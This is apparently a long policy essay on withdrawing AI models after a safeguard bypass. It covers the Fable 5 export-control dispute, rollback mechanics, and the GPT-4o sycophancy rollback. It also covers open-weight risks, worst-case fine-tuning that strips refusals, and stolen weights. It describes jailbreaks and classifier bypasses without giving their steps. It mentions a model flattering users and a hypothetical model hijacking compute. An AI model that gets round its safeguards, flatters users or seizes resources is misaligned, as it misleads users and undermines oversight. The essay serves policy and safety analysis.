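Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee, had read a copy of Amazon's paper that Anthropic gave her. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concluded that the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work, and that Anthropic could not block it without making Fable 5 worse for defenders.

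Moussouris had also spent years in the American expert group that eventually negotiated exemptions for defensive work from export controls on "intrusion software". An international agreement on arms and sensitive technology had added these controls in 2013, with wording so broad that it also covered people who report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks.

Her opinion deserves weight because she had seen the evidence and has worked for much of her career on reporting and repairing software flaws. But Anthropic chose her to read the paper, and she believed no other outside expert had read it. Nobody with the opposite view had published a comparable assessment of it.

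Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls, and more than 100 security leaders signed it. The signatories argued that models like Mythos were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media. Defense One (2026) reported that they recommended the government make AI rules through a democratic process and give companies "appropriate time" to fix problems.

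The open letter is better evidence about the value of these models to defenders than about the bypass, since Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not read the paper. It also conflicts with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model and than all but the most skilled people. If the signatories are right that such models are not unusual, bypassing Fable 5 is less dangerous, but Anthropic also had less reason to give it such strict safeguards.

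### The terms of return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse, but by Thursday the two sides were reportedly working on a deal that would include a joint framework for judging future jailbreaks.

Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use it, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The permission covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as well as their foreign employees. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, the public version, but the government could check a list of named organisations, whereas Fable 5's safety depended on how its classifiers handled requests from millions of unknown users.

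Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In the letter, he said that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. He reserved the right to restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

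The main technical change was the new classifier, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases but also produced more false positives. Anthropic said any answers that still got through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws when Anthropic tested them. Someone repeating Amazon's demonstration might therefore have got similar help from the weaker model. If Anthropic was right about the bypass, the new classifier made almost no difference to attackers. The classifier would have mattered more if the technique could also unlock something only Fable 5 could do.

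Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would hurt defenders. She was wrong about the reported technique, which Anthropic largely blocked, but the fix did hurt defenders. In July, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". Anthropic relaxed some of these restrictions in September with Fable 5.1.

Anthropic also made broader promises to the government. It would give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and its staff would help officials run tests. It would quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it built in response, so that officials could test them independently. It also promised computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and said it would work towards a voluntary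 industry-wide standard.

These promises could prevent a repeat of 12 June, because officials would know more about a model before its release and the developer would tell them about a serious bypass. But neither Anthropic nor Lutnick published a threshold for restricting a model again. The settlement may therefore be temporary, as the title of the law firm Spencer Fane's analysis, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), suggests.

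### Effects on other developers and countries

The dispute affected OpenAI before it ended. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners, at the government's request, and delayed the public launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

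The threat may make developers cooperate, but it could also make them more secretive. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order would discourage developers from being open with the government. Outside researchers could also become less open if they expect that reporting a modest bypass could get a model withdrawn for all its users.

After the shutdown, the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Lawfare wrote that users around the world had lost trust, and that this would be hard to repair even after the government reversed its decision. The Japanese developer Sakana soon advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

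## How practical is it to withdraw a model people already use?

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours, but dealing with the effects on customers is harder. When Anthropic introduced its first safety policy in 2023, it assured businesses that the policy would not "disrupt availability of our products". Someone then asked online what would happen if a model turned out to be more dangerous than expected months after release, when customers had already built critical systems on it. An Anthropic employee answered that "de-deployment would suck", and that this was one reason the company should try very hard to avoid that situation.

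### Switching off a hosted model

Customers' software reaches a hosted model by sending requests over the internet, and each request names the model to use. To withdraw a model, the developer can reject requests that name it or answer them with a different model. In a chat app, the developer also controls the menu of models, so it can move everyone to an older model without asking users to do anything.

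Business software is harder to move to another model. Many companies request a pinned version, a fixed copy that the developer has promised not to change, because they tested their product with that copy. If the developer rejects those requests, the product stops working until someone edits it. If the developer substitutes an older model, the product keeps running but may behave in ways nobody has tested. For example, the older model might format its answers differently, or accept less text at a time, so that longer requests fail. Anthropic normally gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, but in an emergency they might get none.

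*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, analyses how developers could respond when a released model proves dangerous. Besides milder restrictions, it describes several kinds of shutdown. A developer can take the model off the market, cut power to the machines that run it, destroy the model and its data, or ban its return until independent reviewers approve. Taking the model off the market is normally enough to stop a jailbreak, because attackers can no longer reach it. Cutting the power makes more sense if the model itself is acting dangerously, as in one of the paper's scenarios, where a model hijacks computing power meant for other users.

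O'Brien and colleagues add that a developer may also have to withdraw earlier versions if it isn't clear that going back to one would solve the problem. For example, far more of 0DIN's known jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.8 than on Fable 5, so a rollback from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 would give attackers a model that is easier to jailbreak. The rollback would reduce the danger only if Opus 4.8 lacked the ability that made the jailbreak serious.

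Cloud partners also complicate a shutdown. A company such as Amazon that sells access to Anthropic's models may run a copy itself. If one partner is slow to act, attackers can keep using the model through that partner. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep records of who hosts each copy and sign contracts that require partners to carry out a decision to restrict the model.

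Even a complete shutdown can't take back what attackers already have. If someone has used a jailbreak to get a dangerous design and shared it, withdrawing the model can only prevent further misuse of the model itself.

### Earlier reversals

OpenAI's rollback of an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-documented example of a company replacing a model for safety reasons. The update led ChatGPT to flatter users, encourage their anger and endorse impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that this behaviour raised concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

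OpenAI finished releasing its GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. It began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Free users got the old version back before paying users, according to a post by Sam Altman in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

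The new version of GPT-4o behaved badly in ordinary use, without an attacker bypassing its safeguards. This was partly because OpenAI had trained it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before launch that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because its measurements looked good and trial users liked it. The rollback was unusually easy because the previous version had been in service only days earlier and customers had had little time to build around the new one.

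OpenAI had a much harder time removing GPT-4o altogether. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. The removal had nothing to do with safety, and developers could still use GPT-4o through the API. Many users protested that they had lost a model they relied on for work or felt attached to. Within about a day, Altman promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and he later called the sudden removal a mistake. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with two weeks' notice.

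On 22 February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people but left the rest of Gemini running. The chatbot had produced historically inaccurate pictures, such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said a few days later that he hoped to restore the feature within a couple of weeks. Google began restoring it at the end of August, first for paying users. A developer can badly misjudge how long a repair will take, even when it controls the whole system and nobody is attacking it.

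xAI restricted Grok in stages. Around the turn of 2026, people used its image editor on the social network X to undress women and children in photographs. On 9 January xAI limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could abuse the tool but left it available to anyone willing to pay. Five days later, X announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, for subscribers as well. In the meantime, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok altogether.

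| Reversal | What the company withdrew | Duration | Was it about safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, February 2024 | Images of people | About six months | Mainly accuracy and bias |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | One update, replaced by the previous version | Permanent; the rollback took about 24 hours | Yes |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | The whole model, but only in ChatGPT | A few days for paying users | No |
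| Grok, January 2026 | Some image generation and editing | No end date announced | Yes |

None of these companies was responding to a jailbreak that unlocked help with weapons or cyberattacks, so their cases are more useful for understanding how withdrawal works than for deciding when to use it. They suggest that withdrawal is much easier when a product is new. OpenAI reversed the April update after three days. O'Brien and colleagues give two older examples: Microsoft pulled its abusive chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, a science model that produced false information, after three days. Fable 5 had been public for three days when its 19-day suspension began. GPT-4o, by contrast, had been in ChatGPT for 15 months when OpenAI removed it, and the company backed down almost immediately.

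No developer appears to have withdrawn a leading model for safety reasons after businesses had depended on it for a year. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that companies would become less willing to pull models as more products came to rely on them.

### What a withdrawal costs

The developer loses income as soon as a model goes offline, because business customers usually pay for each use. Some of them will move to a competitor and stay there. Rolling back to an older model limits the loss, since customers can still pay to use it. Contracts that guarantee a minimum uptime can add to the loss. O'Brien and colleagues warn that such guarantees could push a developer to restore a dangerous model too early, and recommend exceptions for emergencies.

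Customers' losses depend on what they use the model for. A marketing firm might lose a few days of work, but interrupting a service used by a hospital, an energy company or a mental health app could put people in danger. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers and these customers agree on a substitute in advance and write it into their contract. The substitute could be an older model, conventional software or human staff.

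Keeping a backup is sensible advice, but it will be hard to follow for long. A business that has used a model for two years may no longer employ the people who used to do the work. Its backup may also depend on another developer's model, which could have the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues themselves note that customers may neglect their backups even if a contract requires them. A developer could test customers' backups with a short planned outage, much as companies test whether they can restore lost data.

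A developer could also keep the model running for a short list of critical customers. This would avoid the worst disruption, but attackers would have a strong incentive to break into those customers' accounts. A company in one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios rejects the idea for that reason. The risk is realistic, since Anthropic has already seen attackers misuse its models with credentials stolen from businesses.

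Competition makes these costs harder to accept, because the developer that withdraws a model bears them while a less careful rival gains customers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, a mutual insurance scheme like those in shipping, in which developers would jointly cover part of the losses when a member had to withdraw a model. The scheme would need strict rules on payouts, or a careless developer could release a weakly protected model and leave the other members to pay for its withdrawal.

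When a model is withdrawn, security teams lose a tool for finding and fixing flaws, as many of them complained in June. They may also have fewer alternatives than attackers, because a criminal can switch to any model that works, while a bank's security team usually can't start sending its code to an unfamiliar model right away.

### Where the misuse goes

The benefits of withdrawal depend on what attackers do next. Suppose a share *s* of them switch to another model that is *r* times as useful to them as the original. Withdrawal then prevents a fraction 1 − *s* × *r* of the harm. If 80% of attackers switch to a model that is 90% as useful, withdrawal prevents 28% of the harm (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). If the same share switch but the best substitute is only 25% as useful, withdrawal prevents 80%.

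These numbers are hypothetical, but AISI has measured how good the substitutes are at cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The strongest open-weight model tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.AI released in June 2026. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on short tasks that test particular hacking skills. On longer simulated attacks against computer networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

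Safeguards would do little to stop an attacker who switched to an open-weight model, since AISI reports that they barely interfered with its tests. Switching could also save money, as a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either of the Claude models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a later open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks and did not refuse them, but was still far behind the leading American models.

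Withdrawing a closed model more than about seven months old may do little to stop cyberattacks, because attackers can probably download a comparable open-weight model. Withdrawing a brand-new model can achieve much more, especially if the model is a big advance. AISI says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen, and that its measurements do not show whether open-weight models will match them as quickly as they matched earlier models. The gap between closed and open-weight models might also be different in biology, which AISI did not test for this comparison.

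Withdrawing a model becomes harder on customers over time, as they come to depend on it. Withdrawal is therefore easiest on them in the first few weeks after release, which is also when it is most useful against attackers. A developer could make early withdrawal easier by keeping the previous model ready to take over and advising customers not to rely entirely on the new one yet.

### Open-weight models can't be recalled

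A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the GPT-4o rollback with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. If OpenAI deleted the official copy, the copies people had already made would remain.

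Users can also remove the usual safeguards once a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer can supply classifiers with the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave them off. Refusal training is part of the model itself, but users can undo it by fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards. Once someone shares an altered model, others can download it without having the skill to make it.

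A fix released later protects only the people who choose to install it. This works for a business that wants a safer product, but an attacker will keep the old version.

Governments and companies can still make a dangerous open-weight model harder to get. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that an American ban could cover websites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies that rent out computers. Most ordinary users would lose access, but the ban would be hard to enforce against copies held abroad. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

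Cloud computing is the most promising place to block use of the largest models, because few people own the hardware to run them. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that most large-scale AI use runs in data centres owned by cloud companies, and that these companies could help to identify harmful customers and cut off their access. This would do little against a well-funded group with its own computers, or against a dangerous model small enough to run on a few machines.

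Permanence is also one of the attractions of open-weight models. AISI notes that they give users a dependable base that no provider can change or discontinue. A business that built its product on one would not have to worry about an overnight withdrawal like Fable 5's. But a developer can't give businesses this permanence without also giving it to attackers, who can keep using the same model.

### Testing for the worst case

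Anthropic's case for releasing Claude Opus 4 relied on effective jailbreaks being rare and on the company catching and fixing them. That case doesn't work for an open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards and the developer can't see what they do with it. The developer has to show before release that the model would be acceptably safe even after a skilled attacker had removed the safeguards and trained it to be more dangerous.

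OpenAI tried to find out what an attacker could turn gpt-oss into. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) note that developers of other recent open-weight models had reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which is weak evidence of what it could do after an attacker modified it. They imagined an attacker with expert knowledge, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then took that attacker's role, using OpenAI's best training methods.

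OpenAI researchers first produced a version of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused requests but kept its general abilities. They then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model. The comparison was useful because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High capability threshold in both subjects.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. The two models performed about equally well on separate tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio. In cybersecurity, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and the extra training made little difference. Without hints, none of the models could complete a simulated network attack. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded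 that even the altered model did not reach the High threshold.

Wallace and colleagues also asked whether gpt-oss would add to the danger from open-weight models already available. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. They concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. They had not given rival models the same dangerous training as gpt-oss, so the comparison probably overstated how much danger gpt-oss added.

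The study is good evidence about what an attacker could have done in August 2025, because few outsiders could match OpenAI's training methods. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have found the model's full abilities. Their training data was limited, the model's software tools were simple, and most of the biology tests used harmless stand-ins for weapons work. Attackers can also keep trying for years, with methods that didn't exist when OpenAI ran its tests. If one of them succeeds, OpenAI can't reverse the release.

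Comparing a new open-weight model with earlier ones can also mislead, because each release can look acceptable when it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, even as the series as a whole becomes dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and recommended considering absolute risk as well. A fixed threshold matters even more for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because the developer of a hosted model can reconsider after release.

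The argument for gpt-oss also worked only because the model was not very dangerous. OpenAI could not make the same argument for GPT-6 Astra, whose cyber abilities it has placed at the Critical threshold. The case for releasing Astra depends on safeguards that anyone with the weights could remove.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out recommendations from Z.AI, a Chinese developer, and Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety. They argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because more people can modify it and nobody can supervise them all. They recommend full publication only if the risk is broadly acceptable for likely modified versions as well as the original. A developer can't undo the release of a model it later finds too dangerous, so for that case the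 framework can only suggest responses by the wider community.

Tse and colleagues also recommend releasing a model in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then offered it more widely as a hosted service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This looks like an improvement on GLM-5.2, for which Z.AI published no safety framework, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

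In a staged release, the developer hosts the model before publishing its weights, so it can still withdraw the model until the weights are out. The developer can also learn from real use, which may reveal problems that tests missed. But a few weeks of hosted use can't show what people will do with the weights, since hosted users can't alter the model freely. The developer still needs to run worst-case tests and be willing to cancel publication if the results are bad.

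### Can developers build safeguards into the weights?

Publishing a model would be less risky if its safeguards were very hard to remove, but safeguards added after a model has acquired its knowledge have performed poorly so far. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five whose creators had tried to protect them against tampering. The researchers were able to remove much of every model's resistance to harmful requests while leaving its general abilities largely intact.

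Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better than adding safeguards after training. If a model never learned a subject, an attacker has to teach it rather than just unlock it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reported that models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments), more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

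Not every attempt at filtering training data has worked. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as a similar one trained without that reduction. This may be because OpenAI removed much less than a developer would to keep nearly all knowledge of a subject out of a model.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to go further than filtering by actively suppressing a subject while the model learned everything else. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Restoring that knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. Their model had only a billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, so the result may not hold for those.

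Another technique confines dangerous knowledge to one part of the model during training, so the developer can remove that part. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that one training run can then produce two models, one with the dangerous ability for trusted users and one without it for everybody else. This would suit a developer that wants to publish a model's weights while giving vetted biologists fuller help through a hosted service.

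These methods share some limits. Tse and colleagues note that a model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it in a prompt or lets the model search for it. Filtering is also easier in some subjects than others. A developer might remove detailed virology from a model that mainly writes software, but finding security flaws and fixing them require much of the same knowledge, so removing enough of it to prevent attacks would probably also make the model poor at defending software.

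Casper and colleagues conclude that an attacker with enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work too burdensome. This is still worth doing, because if restoring a dangerous ability takes scarce data and expert skill, most criminals will fail, and those who could succeed may not need the model's help. A developer therefore has to estimate how hard the safeguards are to remove and explain which attackers they would stop. The estimate may become outdated, as it may for hosted models, but the developer of an open-weight model can't strengthen the copies already in circulation.

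### Stolen weights

If someone steals the weights of a hosted model, the developer loses control of that copy as if it had published them. The thief can run the model without classifiers or monitoring, and can fine-tune away its refusals. Closing the public service would not affect the thief, but it would take the model away from everyone else, including defenders who might need it against the thief's attacks.

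Weights can spread quickly once they leave a developer's control. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA models, and somebody posted them publicly within about a week. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but people had already downloaded and shared them.

A theft could still be a reason to restrict the hosted model. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, attackers use a leaked model to find ways around the safeguards of another company's stronger model, faster than that company can block them. The company takes its model offline, trains its defences against attacks produced with the leaked model, and then restores the service. A thief with the weights of the hosted model itself could study it for as long as they liked without triggering the developer's monitors.

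The decision to release a model like GPT-6 Astra with safeguards also depends on keeping its weights secure. Worst-case tests can show how dangerous a stolen copy would be, and the more dangerous it would be, the more the developer needs to spend on preventing theft.

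## Who should decide on withdrawal, and by what rule?

When Fable 5 went offline, the United States had not settled who may order a model's withdrawal, or on what evidence. Some people would leave the decision to the developer. Others want developers to commit to published conditions for withdrawal, or want a regulator to decide under a statute. More cautious people think developers should offer the most dangerous capabilities only to vetted users, because filters alone can't contain them.

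### Leaving it to the developer

Most developers now judge each bypass individually and patch it if they can. Anthropic defended this approach to narrow jailbreaks when it objected to the June order, although it said in the same statement that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statute. OpenAI's policy proposal, published about a week before Anthropic's, also seems to leave the decision with the company. It provides for an outside evaluator who cannot block a deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

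The main argument for this approach is that the developer knows the most. It has the usage logs, and it can quickly try a reported technique on more dangerous requests. It can also choose a response that fits the problem, such as blocking one subject for two days. Most bypasses unlock little, so withdrawing the model every time would hurt users a lot and barely slow attackers. The security experts who wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick in June argued that taking the best tools from defenders "without a good reason" was itself dangerous, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune.

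But the developer has a conflict of interest, because withdrawing a model could reduce its income. It can also make the decision only as long as the government lets it. A source familiar with officials' thinking told Axios that the June order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the bypass seriously and "moved to fix or pause access".

### Binding the developer in advance

A developer could instead publish a trigger before launch and promise to withdraw the model if a bypass meets it. Anthropic's old de-deploy clause came close to this. Some of the best evidence that such promises work comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the first safety frameworks in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something very similar to the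 old policy, because the work needed help from busy teams across the company and the policy gave them a common goal. He thinks a promise can motivate a company without being ironclad, because companies want to avoid the embarrassment of missing a public standard.

Karnofsky nevertheless pushed for the policy to become less binding, because it is hard to know years ahead which promises will prove right. A bad promise can impose large commercial costs for little safety, and staff may then satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. He also felt that the old thresholds distorted Anthropic's risk assessments. GovAI explains that declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it. But GovAI also thought that losing the pause commitment weakened public scrutiny. Breaking the commitment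 would have attracted more scrutiny than a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but justifies deployment.

The distortion is worst if the company itself decides whether it has reached the trigger. The company would find it harder to dispute a trigger based on an outsider's result, such as a government tester finding a universal jailbreak in under ten hours.

A company can still change its promise. A critic in the *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* comment thread recalled that Anthropic employees had described the old policy as an explicit commitment and told the critic to hold the company to it. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an essay in favour of such policies, had argued that voluntary action would not be enough but that the policies would make effective regulation easier. On that view, a company's trigger for withdrawing a model is most useful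 as a draft for a legal one.

### Giving the decision to a regulator

Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI says AI needs a referee who is not also a player, and wants government to have the authority. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, favours a technically capable agency, outside audits and legal liability, with neither side in full control. Both spoke to Axios for *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Rozenshtein likewise concluded that if the federal government wants to switch models on and off, Congress has to set meaningful standards and a defined process.

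A statute can also bind a company's competitors, which the company's own promise cannot. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". A regulator can apply one test to every hosted model sold in its country, which leaves attackers fewer models to switch to.

Toner would put less weight on checks before release, which are likely to be rushed because companies are in a hurry to launch. She suggests assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter. This would also give a regulator routine opportunities to reconsider models already on sale.

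Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) describes several options for a blocking power. An agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, or if its independent evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked enough time and access. The agency could also act if an assessment found that the developer's models posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. It could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models and, "in extreme cases", limits on access to models already in use. To prevent abuse, the agency might have to sue for these remedies. It could take temporary measures against imminent dangers, but these measures would lapse unless a court upheld them. Another option is to forbid the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

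That last option would make it hard to respond to a new jailbreak. Developers would only have to publish risk reports every six months, and the evaluator would review the latest one. If someone found a serious jailbreak between reports, the agency might lack the finding it needed to act. It might not hear about the jailbreak at all, because Anthropic's list of reportable incidents, like California's, leaves out jailbreaks that nobody has yet used to cause harm. A legislature could close these gaps by making confirmed universal jailbreaks reportable and requiring a new evaluation within days.

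Officials may also abuse the power, or appear to abuse it. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a "cloud of suspicion" that senior American officials pick favourites for personal and political reasons. Kahn cites an unnamed source who suggested that Anthropic had worsened tensions by asking Katie Moussouris to review Amazon's report, because the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". A reviewer's politics are irrelevant to whether a bypass is dangerous, and officials would find it harder to act on such considerations if they had to justify a withdrawal in court.

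### Keeping dangerous capabilities to vetted users

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends that developers promote access to the least dangerous cyber capabilities, vet the users of riskier ones, and deny access by default to the most dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) would let verified experts, such as virologists, use capabilities that are also useful for weapons, and would revoke access for anyone who tried to jailbreak the model. *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, an online post, goes further and would have selected users test a new model until they stopped finding dangerous capabilities. If that never happened, the model would never be released to the public.

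A classifier has to withstand everyone with an account, whereas vetting users reduces the number of possible attackers and lets the developer know who they are. An emergency withdrawal is also less disruptive when access is limited to vetted users, because the public hasn't built anything on the model.

Developers already do part of this. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers and to government and corporate partners. Anthropic does much the same with Mythos 5, but it also sold Fable 5 to the public behind classifiers. Under a strict version of this position, Anthropic would have had to keep Fable 5 off the market too, unless it could remove the dangerous capabilities from the model itself.

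Restricting Fable 5 to vetted users would have been a serious loss, because most people used it for harmless work. Vetting also tends to favour large organisations that a developer already knows over small software firms and independent researchers. And it may help only temporarily, since open-weight models have recently matched closed ones on cyber tasks within four to seven months.

A few months can still be valuable. According to Axios, Anthropic found that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known Windows flaw. Organisations that take weeks to install updates would benefit from a head start on attackers who have such a model.

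Restricting access can also replace a full withdrawal. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes tiers of access whose conditions depend partly on a system's safety tests and incident history. After a serious bypass, a developer could limit a model to vetted users until its safeguards improved.

### A simple decision rule

Whoever decides has to weigh the danger of leaving a model online against the cost of taking it down. Suppose a developer has found a bypass and is working on a fix. Let *p* be the chance each day that the bypass leads to a catastrophe, *L* the loss that the catastrophe would cause, *m* the share of the harm that would happen anyway because attackers would move to rival models, and *C* the daily cost of an outage to everyone affected. The developer should withdraw the model while it builds the fix if

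*p* × *L* × (1 − *m*) > *C*.

Assume a catastrophe would cause $1 trillion in losses and taking the model offline would cost $50 million a day. If the daily chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is $10 million a day, so the model should stay online. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $100 million a day, so the model should come down unless half or more of the misuse would move elsewhere.

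| Daily chance of catastrophe | Share of harm that moves to rivals | Expected harm prevented per day | Decision at an outage cost of $50 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0% | $10 million | Keep online |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0% | $100 million | Withdraw |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20% | $80 million | Withdraw |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | $50 million | Keep online (break-even) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 72% | $28 million | Keep online |

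The cost of the outage includes harm to defenders. If security teams would have used the model to prevent another $60 million a day in damage from attacks, the total cost would be $110 million a day, and keeping the model online would be the better choice even in the second row.

The decision also depends on how long the repair takes, because some costs of an outage are the same however long it lasts. Suppose the daily chance is 1 in 10,000, no misuse moves elsewhere, and withdrawal permanently drives away customers worth $200 million. Each day offline saves a net $50 million before counting those lost customers, so withdrawal is worthwhile only if the outage lasts more than four days. The developer should leave the model up during a two-day patch but withdraw it for an eight-week redesign.

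The developer should also compare withdrawal with milder measures, such as blocking one subject. If the block removes 90% of the danger and costs $5 million a day, the remaining harm and the cost total $15 million, less than the $50 million cost of an outage. But if the bypass also hides the subject from the classifier, so that the block removes only 20% of the danger, the total is $85 million and withdrawal is better.

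### Where the rule fails

Outsiders can rarely check this calculation. Developers publish how often jailbreaks succeed in tests, but seldom the chance that one leads to a catastrophe or what would be lost by taking the model offline for a day. AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models offers some guidance on how much misuse would move to other models, but only for cyberattacks.

The developers don't know the most important number either, as Anthropic's inconclusive tests for weapons risk showed. A tenfold change in the probability reverses the decision in the table, and reasonable estimates could easily differ by more than that. If the true daily chance might be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is between $1 million and $1 billion a day. Someone who gives the highest estimate a 10% chance of being right would withdraw the model on that basis alone, since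 10% of $1 billion is $100 million, while someone who gives it a 1% chance might not. They disagree about how likely the highest estimate is to be right, which the formula can't settle.

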